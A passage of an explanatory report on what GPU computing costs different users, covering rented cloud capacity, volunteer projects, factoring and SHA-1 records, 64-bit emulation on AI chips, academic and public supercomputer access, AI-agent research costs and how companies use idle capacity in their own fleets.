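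Renting under-used machines in many regions was sensible because each region has limited spare capacity. At $3.10 an hour, $2 million would pay for about 74 years of H100 time, more than twice the GPU time Weis used for RSA-896.

Durant used existing software and joined a search that was already organised. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), a volunteer project founded in 1996, hands out candidates so that people don't test the same ones. Its members relied on CPUs for most of its history. In 2017 the programmer Mihai Preda wrote GpuOwl, a free program that runs the tests on GPUs.

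Volunteer computing projects get capacity without buying it, because people lend them computers that would otherwise be idle and pay for a little extra electricity. The largest example is Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move. In spring 2020, when people wanted to help with COVID-19 research, it passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than any supercomputer of the time. Matching that would take at least 15,000 H100s running at their peak speed for 32-bit arithmetic, and renting them would cost about $1.1 million a day at Silicon Data's price.

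A project can't count on such a response to last, or to come for every purpose. People volunteered because of the pandemic, and many stopped later. They might not volunteer to break a company's encryption key, and an attacker who asked them to would lose any chance of secrecy. Home internet connections are also far too slow for tightly coupled work, so Folding@home runs huge numbers of separate short simulations. Most people who need a result by a certain date are better off renting machines.

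### What makes work suit rented machines

The two most expensive projects in this section, the SHA-1 attack and the prime search, consisted mainly of work that could be split into independent parts. Leurent and Peyrin could therefore use PCs with cheap processors and ordinary networking, at less than half the price of a large cloud provider, and Durant could use GPUs on several continents. Factoring a 1,024-bit RSA key would be harder to divide this way, because the matrix calculation needs a large cluster with fast connections between its machines.

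These projects had no deadline and could also stop and start, as natmchugh's calculation did after its crash. Some attacks have to finish quickly. Leurent and Peyrin explain that a chosen-prefix collision could help an attacker interfere with a secure internet connection while two computers are setting it up, but the attacker would usually have only seconds, or at most several minutes. Doing 71,000 GPU-hours of work in five minutes would take about 850,000 RTX 4090s, even if the work split perfectly among them. In theory the GPU time would still cost $58,000, but no provider could supply that many GPUs for five minutes.

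One person could do so much because free software was available. natmchugh, McPherrin and the 2015 team all used CADO-NFS, which is powerful enough for record computations. Thome (2024), in *Large-scale computations for PKC*, gives reasons for publishing it: other researchers can reproduce the records, reuse parts of the program in different projects, and show that old key sizes are no longer safe. Anyone attempting a harder task may have to write the software, as Lu and Weis did with AI agents. The SHA-1 attack needed two specialists who kept adjusting the code while the rented GPUs sat idle.

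Unreliable machines are much less of a problem when results are easy to check. Anyone can multiply two factors or compare two fingerprints in a fraction of a second, so it doesn't matter if the machine that found them was rented cheaply from an unknown company. Checking a record prime takes longer, but a few machines can do it. These checks only catch false successes, though. A faulty machine can also miss a real prime, and a bug can discard good relations, as Januszewski and Heinrichs discovered. A climate simulation has no such quick test, so researchers may have to rerun it or compare it with observations before they trust it.

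An attempt to break a 1,024-bit key would still produce a result that is easy to check, and it might have no deadline. But it would need the cluster, and there is no public GPU software for it. It would also cost much more than any individual here has spent. The earlier estimate of $27 million is over 13 times Durant's budget and may be too low. In September a commenter on Hacker News cited an estimate by Weis of about 2,000 GPU-years, which would cost nearly $60 million at Lu's price.

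## Which scientific work is held back by the cost of GPUs?

The cost of GPUs most affects simulations that need both a large linked cluster and very precise arithmetic, such as climate models. The newest GPUs are poor value for this work because their makers design them for AI, which uses much less precise arithmetic. The same chips suit protein shape prediction and drug screening, which one laboratory can afford to do on a modest scale. University researchers typically have only a few GPUs each. Public supercomputers provide far more for free, but researchers have to apply for time and wait.

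### Why simulations gain little from AI chips

Climate models, fluid dynamics and lattice quantum chromodynamics (which calculates how quarks bind into protons and other particles) all use a grid and, like weather forecasting, are tightly coupled. They therefore need one well-connected cluster, which is the hardest kind of capacity to rent.

Climate models can use almost any amount of computing. Halving the horizontal spacing of a model's grid gives four times as many columns of air, and the model usually has to take time steps half as long, so it needs eight times as much computing. If GPUs became ten times cheaper, the same budget would pay for a grid only about 2.2 times finer.

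Many of these programs use 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant decimal digits, while 32-bit numbers hold about seven. If a program stores a total of 100,000,000 as a 32-bit number and adds 1, the total doesn't change, because the next number that 32 bits can represent is 100,000,008. A simulation that makes millions of small additions can lose all of them this way.

AI models work well with numbers of 8 bits or fewer, and chipmakers have redesigned their GPUs to suit them. The table combines peak speeds from *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) and *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) with Silicon Data's November rental prices. Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. The H100's speed follows from Matsuoka's calculation that 64-bit speed fell by a factor of up to 50 between that chip and the B300.

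| GPU | 64-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Rental price per hour | Cost of 10¹⁸ 64-bit operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 65 | – | $3.10 | $13 |
| B200 | 40 | 4,500 | $6.94 | $48 |
| B300 | 1.3 | 5,000 | $7.59 | $1,600 |
| Rubin | 33 | 17,500 | – | – |

The last column is calculated from peak speeds, which real programs don't reach. The H100 also reaches 65 trillion operations per second only when multiplying matrices, and is about half as fast at other 64-bit arithmetic. It is still the cheapest of the three for 64-bit work. The B300 is newer than the B200 and costs more to rent, but is about 30 times slower at 64-bit arithmetic.

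Many programs lose less than the table suggests, because they spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. Matsuoka's example is a simple grid calculation that does half an operation for each byte it reads. A B300 can read 8 trillion bytes a second, enough for 4 trillion operations, but it can do only 1.3 trillion operations in that time. The calculation therefore runs at about a third of the speed the memory would allow.

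Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 131 parts of 11 scientific programs and benchmarks on an AMD GPU with fast 64-bit arithmetic, and found that memory speed limited most of them. They project that arithmetic would limit about 50 of the 131 on Rubin and about 100 on AMD's MI455X, an AI chip that performs only 5 trillion 64-bit operations a second.

The cost of GPUs will also affect researchers who rely on public supercomputers. Design & Reuse's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers World-Class Supercomputers for Science* (2026) lists the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany and two US national facilities among those building their next machines around NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs.

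### Building precise results from rough arithmetic

Software can emulate 64-bit arithmetic by combining several low-precision calculations into one precise result. The usual method for matrices, the Ozaki scheme, has two versions. The first splits each number into pieces, as in long multiplication, where 47 × 83 becomes 40 × 80 + 40 × 3 + 7 × 80 + 7 × 3. A 64-bit number needs seven or eight 8-bit pieces, so multiplying two matrices can take up to 64 low-precision matrix multiplications, though the program can skip some that barely affect the answer.

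The second version uses remainders. To multiply 47 by 83, it first divides each number by 15, which leaves remainders of 2 and 8. Their product, 16, leaves 1 when divided by 15. The same steps with 16 and 17 as divisors leave 13 and 8. The only whole number from 0 to 4,079 that leaves these three remainders is 3,901, the product of 47 and 83. Full 64-bit accuracy with 8-bit whole numbers takes 15 or 16 divisors, and each needs only one rough matrix multiplication.

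Świrydowicz and colleagues timed the second version on square matrices of different sizes. These are their speeds, in trillions of operations per second, at settings meant to preserve 64-bit accuracy:

| Rows and columns | B200, native | B200, emulated | GB300, native | GB300, emulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 27.1 | 7.7 | 1.05 | 4.6 |
| 4,096 | 35.2 | 73.8 | 1.10 | 30.8 |
| 32,768 | 36.1 | 126.6 | 1.10 | 74.2 |

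On the largest matrices, emulation sped up a B200 by a factor of 3.5 and a GB300 by a factor of 67. On the smallest matrices in the table, it made the B200 slower, because splitting the numbers and reassembling the results took longer than the multiplication. Emulation also raised total memory use from 37.5 gigabytes to as much as 120 for matrices with 40,960 rows and columns.

The emulated results closely matched native ones in ordinary tests. In a harder test, Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied the columns of one matrix by various powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which leaves the true product unchanged. The native results did not change, but the emulated ones became less accurate as the range of powers widened, and eventually were badly wrong. A program that mixes very large and very small quantities could have the same problem.

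Software can guard against such errors. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025), by NVIDIA researchers, describes a system that examines the data, estimates how many bits the calculation needs, and switches to native 64-bit arithmetic when emulation would be unsafe or slow. But a B300 performs only 1.3 trillion native 64-bit operations a second.

Scientists may also have to recheck their programs. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that emulated results are not bit-for-bit identical to native ones. Emulated results may be easier to check in one respect, since Świrydowicz and colleagues got exactly the same ones on three different GPUs, while the native results varied slightly.

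A bigger limitation is that this kind of emulation speeds up only the multiplication of large, dense matrices. Świrydowicz and colleagues examined 11 programs and benchmarks, and in ten of them such multiplication was not the main work. They estimate that less than 10% of scientific supercomputing can benefit from the emulation. All six work for AMD, which plans to sell a GPU with strong 64-bit arithmetic, the MI430X, in 2027. But their argument also counts against AMD's MI455X, and anyone can rerun their tests.

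Matsuoka, who directs a supercomputing centre at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, argues that emulation could do much more. Programmers could rewrite many other calculations as matrix multiplications and keep the intermediate results on the chip, so that emulation used little extra memory. Matsuoka's model suggests that most common types of calculation could then run as fast as memory allows. One exception is the three-dimensional Fourier transform, which many turbulence simulations use. Unless the hardware changed, it would take around five to seven times as long on a B300 as it would if memory speed were the only limit.

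Most of the speeds Matsuoka gives are predictions from a model, and reaching them would take a lot of programming. AI agents may make that programming cheaper, as they did for factoring. Until someone rewrites and tests the large climate and physics programs, a group with an existing 64-bit simulation will usually get better value from H100s than from newer chips. H100s will become harder to find as owners retire them.

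### Work that suits AI chips

Molecular screening tests a long list of possible drugs against a protein to see which might bind to it. Each test is independent, so the work can run on cheap machines in different places. Protein-structure prediction is also easy to divide, because a trained AI model can process each protein separately. Training a scientific AI model requires processors to exchange data as they run, but it uses the low-precision arithmetic that new GPUs do best.

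*How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude used existing AI models to design small proteins that would attach to particular targets. In one set-up, Claude worked on all the targets at once and could use up to 12,500 H100-hours over 48 hours, which would cost about $39,000 at Silicon Data's price. In another, it worked on each target separately and could use up to 2,500 H100-hours per target, or about $7,800.

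Outside laboratories made and tested the designs, and found proteins that attached to 14 of the 15 targets. About 35% of the designs succeeded when the Claude model worked on one target at a time, compared with 27% when it worked on all the targets together. The extra GPU time, the narrower task, or both may have helped. Either way, a laboratory with an ordinary research grant could pay for a few targets.

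Cheap GPUs don't help researchers whose data can't leave a particular machine. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) describes a competition to predict who would have a child. Teams that used records covering a whole population had to work on a secure computer without internet access and could not export individuals' data. GPU time was limited to about 1,200 node-hours in total (a node is one machine, here with several GPUs). One team later used about 4,000 node-hours to train a model from scratch. Renting that much time would cost only about $52,000 even if each node had eight A100s, but the team could not have moved the data to a rented machine.

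### What university researchers have

*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. Most were doctoral students, and they generally relied on their institution's own GPUs. Several complained about long waits. One sometimes waited two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer before conference deadlines.

In a 2024 survey, a typical AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. On four GPUs, the 240,000 GPU-hours of the earlier million-dollar example would take nearly seven years. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that is probably this one. The survey is small, and its organisers recruited people through social media and academic chat channels, where researchers frustrated by a shortage may have been more likely to answer.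 It also covers only AI researchers, so it provides little evidence about climate scientists.

At a workshop described in *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), David Bau of Northeastern University said that researchers in his laboratory had about one GPU each for developing ideas and shared a handful of eight-GPU machines for larger experiments. Another participant found that storing large datasets cost too much, and a robotics group needed faster CPUs more than GPUs.

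The number of GPUs can be a misleading measure of computing power. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) studied work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI, and found that institutions with more total computing speed tended to publish more papers and get more citations. The number of GPUs was less strongly and less consistently related to both. This doesn't prove that faster computers lead to better research, because a successful group can also raise more money for equipment.

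University laboratories often buy gaming cards to save money. At the 2024 prices in *$100K or 100 Days*, an RTX 3090 gaming card cost $1,300 and did 70 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while an A100 cost $19,000 and did 310 trillion. The RTX 3090 did more than three times as many operations per dollar, but it had only 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the A100's 80, so it could not hold many of the larger models.

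Companies have far more to spend than universities. Allen and Taufer examined 146 R1 universities, the most research-intensive in the US. In states that traditionally receive less federal research funding, the median university spent $6.1 million a year on computing research, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere. If all of that money went to H100s at the March 2026 contract price, it would rent about 300 and 720 GPUs, but in practice much of it pays for people. By comparison, an AI company may sign a contract for 24,000 newer GPUs.

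Researchers who want to study the largest AI models have the least chance of catching up. The computing power used to train notable models has doubled about every five months, according to Allen and Taufer. At that rate, it would grow nearly 800-fold during a four-year doctorate. Industry produced almost 90% of notable models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI found none from universities.

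### Free time on public machines

Public programmes let researchers use powerful machines without paying for them. An applicant usually starts with a small allocation to test the program, then submits a proposal that explains the scientific question, estimates the computing time, and shows that the program runs efficiently. Expert reviewers compare the proposals. Successful applicants receive computing hours, and their jobs then wait in a queue until enough of the machine is free.

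The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US programme that gives researchers access to computers, data and AI models from federal agencies and companies. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a guide from a university computing service, recommends NAIRR for training jobs that need hundreds of A100 or H100 GPUs. Allen and Taufer report that NAIRR supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. This figure includes only those who got resources, and many more may have wanted them.

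*NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, by Granted AI, a company that helps people apply for grants, puts NAIRR's total capacity at about 3.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. One AI company's cluster of 24,000 B300 GPUs has a peak about 14 times higher, if both figures refer to similar arithmetic. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre. NSF says the centre will coordinate the providers, run the application website and train users, so the award does not by itself buy many more GPUs.

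The US Department of Energy's machines are better suited to large simulations. Its ALCC programme awards time on Frontier, Aurora and other supercomputers once a year, and now accepts projects lasting up to three years, according to Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026*. Researchers apply separately for Perlmutter, which has more than 7,000 A100 GPUs, and those who want GPU time must show that their programs are ready to use it. Using all of Perlmutter's GPUs for a year would cost about $100 million at Silicon Data's price for an A100, so a successful applicant can receive far more computing than a typical research grant could buy.

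Applying takes time and staff, which some universities lack. The Department of Energy announced a $293 million competition for AI in science in March 2026, with the first deadline about six weeks later. Allen and Taufer point out that a university with an experienced team and existing partners can respond to such a call much more easily. They also report that R1 universities accounted for 71% of the users of NSF's shared national computers between 2014 and 2023, and about three quarters of the computing time. Large institutions kept their advantage even though access was free, but they also employ more of the researchers who need supercomputers.

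Europe shares its largest public machines through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). According to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), its JUPITER system was among the world's ten most powerful in November 2026, and its second exascale machine, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027. An exascale machine can do at least 10¹⁸ 64-bit operations a second. It would take about 770,000 B300s to reach that speed with their native 64-bit arithmetic.

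EuroHPC also has a quicker route for small companies and beginners. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* offers them computing time within two working days, first come, first served, to try out the technology. That would be enough to test a program but probably not to run a major simulation.

The European Union plans much larger centres for AI, and in July 2026 it invited bids to build seven of these "gigafactories", according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, put their combined cost at about €30 billion in November, Xinhua reports. At the earlier estimate of $104,000 per GPU, which includes the rest of the data centre, that would pay for at least 40,000 GPUs at each site. Whether climate scientists benefit will depend on which chips the centres buy and how much time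 they reserve for public research.

The UK's AI Research Resource includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, and the Dawn supercomputer in Cambridge. The GH200 contains a GPU of the same generation as the H100, so Isambard-AI is also well suited to 64-bit simulations. In 2025 the government promised to expand the programme's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030.

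### Cloud credits or a university cluster

Companies and public programmes give some researchers cloud credits, which are vouchers for time on a provider's machines. One group at the NSF workshop had $70,000 of credits from Oracle. At $3.10 an hour per GPU, that would pay for 64 H100s for about two weeks. The same work would take nearly eight months on four H100s.

Cloud credits are most valuable when many researchers are busy at once. Researchers in a field share the same conference deadlines, so a university cluster fills up just when they most need it. A cloud provider also has customers in other industries, whose busy periods come at different times. Credits also let researchers choose the GPU that suits each job, such as an H100 for a 64-bit simulation, and let a small college use GPUs without building a machine room.

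The best argument for a university cluster is that owning machines costs less than renting them if they stay busy. *$100K or 100 Days* estimated that buying a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving a similar one from AWS for five years cost about $650,000. If the machine is used every hour for those five years, owning it costs 57 cents per GPU-hour and renting costs $1.86. The ownership figure seems to omit electricity and staff, which a university may pay for from a different budget.

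A cluster is a much worse deal if its GPUs are often idle. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) estimates that academic GPUs typically do useful work less than 30% of the time when each researcher has a separate machine. At 30%, the purchase cost rises from 57 cents to $1.90 per hour of use. That is more than Silicon Data's November rental price of $1.64 for an A100, which a customer pays only while using the machine. If researchers share the GPUs and keep them busy 80% of the time, the cost falls to 71 cents.

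A local cluster also lets students try risky ideas without worrying about the bill, and confidential data can stay on the university's own machines. Credits usually expire, and the company can stop giving them. Most universities would probably do best with a shared cluster for everyday work and credits for busy periods. Neither is likely to provide thousands of linked GPUs for a climate simulation, so climate researchers who need them will still depend on national supercomputers.

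### The cost of research by AI agents

Scientists can now pay for AI agents to search data and write programs. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for 21.5 hours without human input. The work took 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens.

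Anthropic used its Claude Mythos 5 model, which cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Claude Fable 5 Costs Double Opus But Stays Free Until June 22*. At those prices, the search would have cost $2,200 if all the tokens were input and $10,800 if all were output. Agents usually read much more than they write, so the cost was probably closer to $2,200. It could have been even lower if many of the tokens were text that the agents read repeatedly, for which Anthropic charges much less.

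A university laboratory could afford that, and prices are falling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a newer model at $8 and $40 per million tokens, a fifth less than the previous version. But the estimate covers only one search and excludes the cost of the computers that held the database, the scientists' review of the agents' 19 reports, the laboratory tests, and any earlier searches that found nothing.

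The amount of human help is also in dispute. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, called the result essentially the same as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If he is right, the token bill leaves out some of the expertise that made the search succeed.

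Agents can also increase the demand for GPUs. The protein-design experiment gave Claude unlimited tokens but still needed thousands of H100-hours to run the specialised models. An agent that can plan a new experiment every few minutes is not much use to a laboratory that waits three days for each turn on a GPU. As planning and programming become cheaper, waiting for GPUs may slow down more projects.

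Anthropic restricts what its most capable models will do in biology because the same abilities could help someone make a weapon. Life scientists have to apply for fuller access, so a biologist with $10,000 may be able to pay for a search like Anthropic's but still need the company's approval to run it.

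## How does a company's own computing capacity differ from rented capacity?

A company that already pays for its GPUs can run another computation on idle ones for little more than the cost of the electricity. For the 30 GPU-years that Weis used to factor RSA-896, the electricity probably cost between $30,000 and $70,000. Renting the same GPU time would cost $0.9 million at Lu's price of $3.40 per GPU-hour, or $1.8 million at Silicon Data's November price for a B200. Someone inside the company therefore mainly needs permission to use the GPUs, though few organisations have enough of them for a computation this large.

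### Who holds the world's GPUs

The research group Epoch AI measures chip fleets in H100 equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. The total includes AI chips that aren't GPUs, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. This total is a reasonable guide to a fleet's capacity for AI, but a poor guide to its capacity for factoring or climate simulation, which make little use of 8-bit arithmetic.

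Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone has about a quarter of the world's total, the equivalent of 5 million H100s.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that industry's share of total AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell below 20%. The United States had about 75% of the performance and China 15%. These figures come from a database that Epoch AI has since retired. According to Epoch's *GPU Clusters*, the database covered only 10–20% of the world's GPU clusters by performance. It would also omit any cluster that a government keeps secret.

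The newer ownership data puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the older 15%, because the older one covers clusters located in China, the newer one covers chips that Chinese companies own, and the two samples are very different. The 5% also leaves out smuggled chips and any machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. That share amounts to roughly a million H100 equivalents, slightly less than Anthropic alone was using at the time.

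### Contracts that work like ownership

Anthropic owns almost none of the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the largest AI developers had for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. The last column of the table shows who owned most of the chips at the time:

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
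|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | xAI itself |

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at about 16 million, assuming that chips took three months to install, so the five developers used a little under 40%. Smaller AI companies, recommendation systems and all other cloud customers used the rest.

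It can be hard to say whether a data centre's capacity belongs to its owner or its user. Amazon owns the roughly 700,000 Trainium chips at its Project Rainier campus in Indiana, but it built the campus for Anthropic, which is probably the only large user. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in April. Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's models while developing its own.

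According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Microsoft rents machines from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again, while Meta uses rented machines as well as its own. xAI, now part of SpaceX, used to keep most of its chips for itself, but in 2026 it agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports from a securities filing of 10 November that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in contract commitments, most of it for computing and the infrastructure to support it. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of this in the 12 months after September 2026, or about $8 million an hour. At Lu's price, the GPU time for RSA-896 would have cost as much as seven minutes of those payments.

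Anthropic may never have to pay some of the total. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) found that $213.8 billion of the slightly smaller total in an earlier filing depended on conditions or came with a right to terminate. But that filing also left out an estimated $150–175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

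Some of Anthropic's contracts for rented computing capacity require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. For those machines, Anthropic is in much the same position as an owner. Since it pays whether or not the GPUs are busy, running one more job on them costs only the extra spending that job causes.

Even with a long contract, a company that rents computing capacity is more exposed to its suppliers' decisions than one that owns it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers could put their own computing needs first, and that they may learn about its business from the capacity it uses (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). To depend on them less, Anthropic is setting up data centres under a plan called Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the sites and power and manage the buildings. The press calls these data centres Anthropic's "own",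 but they will also be leased, with Anthropic paying $125.2 billion over five years for the computing equipment.

Even the biggest customers don't always get a low price. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second site. If the deal covered only Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-hour, more than twice the going rate for a one-year contract in March. The second site lowers the price by an unknown amount, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is still paying a large premium. Anthropic needed the machines quickly, and few other sites of that size were available.

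### What the same run costs different people

An outsider who wants to repeat Weis's run has to pay for all 262,800 GPU-hours. A company's cost depends on what the GPUs would have been doing instead:

| Who runs it | Cost of each GPU-hour | Cost of 30 GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider renting B200s at Silicon Data's November price | $6.94 | $1.8 million |
| An outsider paying Lu's price | $3.40 | $0.9 million |
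| A company that turns away paying customers to do it | About $7 or more in lost revenue | $1.8 million or more |
| A company using idle GPUs | 12–25 cents of electricity | $32,000–66,000 |

The third row uses Anthropic's results for the second quarter of 2026, when it had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to Forlini. That is a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on computing. If a GPU-hour costs the company $3.40, it would lose about $7 in revenue by taking that hour away from customers. The actual loss would probably be higher, because much of the computing is used for research, which earns nothing directly.

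A factoring run on a company's busiest GPUs could cost the company more than it would cost an outsider. In a quiet hour, the same run on the same GPUs might cost a thirtieth as much. An employee normally pays neither amount, but has to persuade whoever controls the machines that the job is worth running. That person will care mostly about whether it interferes with other work.

Someone with $2 million to rent GPUs can approach several providers and needs only one to accept. An employee who wants to use the company's own GPUs needs permission and can't buy it, however cheap the run would be. The employee can also lose that permission halfway through the run if a more important project needs the GPUs. But a manager may approve a job on idle machines as an interesting experiment when nobody would have approved $1 million to rent a cluster for it.

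### Are idle GPUs free?

A busy GPU uses extra power and cooling that somebody has to pay for, although Lu put the marginal cost of factoring RSA-260 at zero.

The electricity for RSA-896 can be estimated from the power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Including its share of the server and other computing equipment, an H100 uses up to 1.45 kilowatts and a GB200 up to 2.09. Weis has not named the GPU model, so the table gives both. The estimates add 20% for cooling and other losses, and are based on GPUs running at full power throughout and electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, as in the earlier comparison of buying and renting. The rental prices are Silicon Data's from November, with the B200's price used for the GB200.

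| | If the GPUs were H100s | If they were GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| Power per GPU, with cooling | 1.74 kW | 2.51 kW |
| Electricity for 30 GPU-years | 458,000 kWh | 659,000 kWh |
| Cost at 10 cents per kWh | $46,000 | $66,000 |
| Cost of renting the same GPUs | $815,000 | $1.8 million |
| Electricity as a share of the rent | 5.6% | 3.6% |

This is about as much electricity as 40 to 60 American homes use in a year. The cost is proportional to the electricity price, so it would halve at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

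The marginal cost is lower still, because an idle server also uses power for its fans, memory and network connections. If it draws 30% of its full power when idle, which is only a guess, the job adds the other 70%, or $32,000–46,000. By the same method, with the GB200's power figure, Lu's run would have added about $21,000 to an electricity bill, though Lu's employer may not have been the one paying it. If a company rents GPUs at a fixed price that includes electricity, the provider pays for the extra power and the company's own marginal cost is zero.

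A more serious objection than electricity is that a company's own GPUs have other uses. GPUs were scarce for much of 2026, and a company with spare ones could have rented them out or given them to its researchers. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI billions of dollars a year for Colossus 1. Using the machines for anything else would have cost xAI that rent, even though it owned them.

A company can rent out a whole data centre much more easily than machines that are free for a few hours between jobs. Suppose a training job needs 64 linked machines with eight GPUs each, and only 50 are free. The scheduler (the program that assigns machines to jobs) keeps those 50 empty until another 14 finish their work. If that takes three hours, 400 GPUs sit idle and the company loses 1,200 GPU-hours. Finding a customer would take longer than the gap lasts, and the company would have to give an outsider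 access to machines next to its most valuable models.

Sieving can use the gap because the program can abandon its unfinished pieces when the training job is ready to start. About 220 gaps of that size would supply all the GPU-hours that Weis used. According to technews, Weis ran the computation as low-priority jobs between regular ones.

Customer demand also creates gaps in GPU use. An AI company needs enough GPUs for the busiest time of day, so some are used less at night. It also has to order capacity years before it knows how much it will sell. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that having too little capacity would send customers to competitors, while having too much could leave the company unable to pay for it. A company that has to order this far ahead will sometimes have more GPUs than it needs for a while, even during a shortage.

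Cloud providers can make the best use of leftover capacity because they can already sell it as spot capacity. Their marginal cost for a factoring run is therefore often the spot price. An AI company that rents its machines has no such market, and its contract may forbid subletting.

An AI company can still use small gaps in its GPU schedule for its own research. Testing a trained model or generating practice problems for the next one also splits into independent pieces, and researchers rarely run out of experiments to try. A factoring run delays these jobs unless the scheduler starts it only when none are waiting. The GPUs are then nearly free, since the run costs the company only about $50,000 in electricity, slight wear on the equipment and staff time.

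The argument that a company can use its idle GPUs doesn't apply to the linear algebra, which needs a linked cluster that can run without interruption for days. In Lu's run, this step took 467 GPU-days, or about three and a half days on 128 GPUs. Other jobs had to stay off those machines for that long, or a good deal of work would have been wasted. This step is the smallest part of the GPU bill but probably the hardest to get permission for.

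### A thousand GPUs in a fleet of a million

Weis used roughly 1,100 GPUs on average and 2,048 at most. The next table compares that with Anthropic's estimated fleet of 1.19 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, counting a GB200 as 2.53 H100s, as Epoch AI does:

| If Weis's GPUs were | Average share of the fleet | Largest share | Time the whole fleet would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 0.09% | 0.17% | 13 minutes |
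| GB200s | 0.23% | 0.44% | 34 minutes |

The fleet had almost certainly grown by September 2026, so the real shares were probably smaller. However, about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 was in Amazon's Trainium chips and some of the rest was in Google's TPUs, neither of which could run a program written for GPUs. If only a fifth of the fleet consisted of GPUs, the run took up between 0.5% and 1.2% of them on average. A share that small could easily go unnoticed amid the normal variation in a large cluster's usage.

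By the earlier estimate, breaking a 1,024-bit key would occupy 1% of a million H100s for about five weeks. A run that large would be hard to fit into idle time, and the managers who plan the company's capacity would have to know about it. It would still cost the company far less than the $27 million an outsider would need.

How a company divides its computing capacity affects which of its employees could start a very large computation. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve customers and half for research and development, whereas research had the larger share in 2024. Most of the research computing in 2024 went to experiments, and less to the final training of the models OpenAI released. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training.

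These figures show that experiments take up a large part of an AI company's computing capacity, though they come mainly from press reports about spending and don't show how much capacity was idle. Half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would be about 870,000 H100 equivalents. A final training run uses one big cluster for weeks under close supervision, while experiments vary in size, start and stop constantly, and belong to many people. Experiments therefore leave more gaps between jobs, and a job on a thousand GPUs looks ordinary among them.

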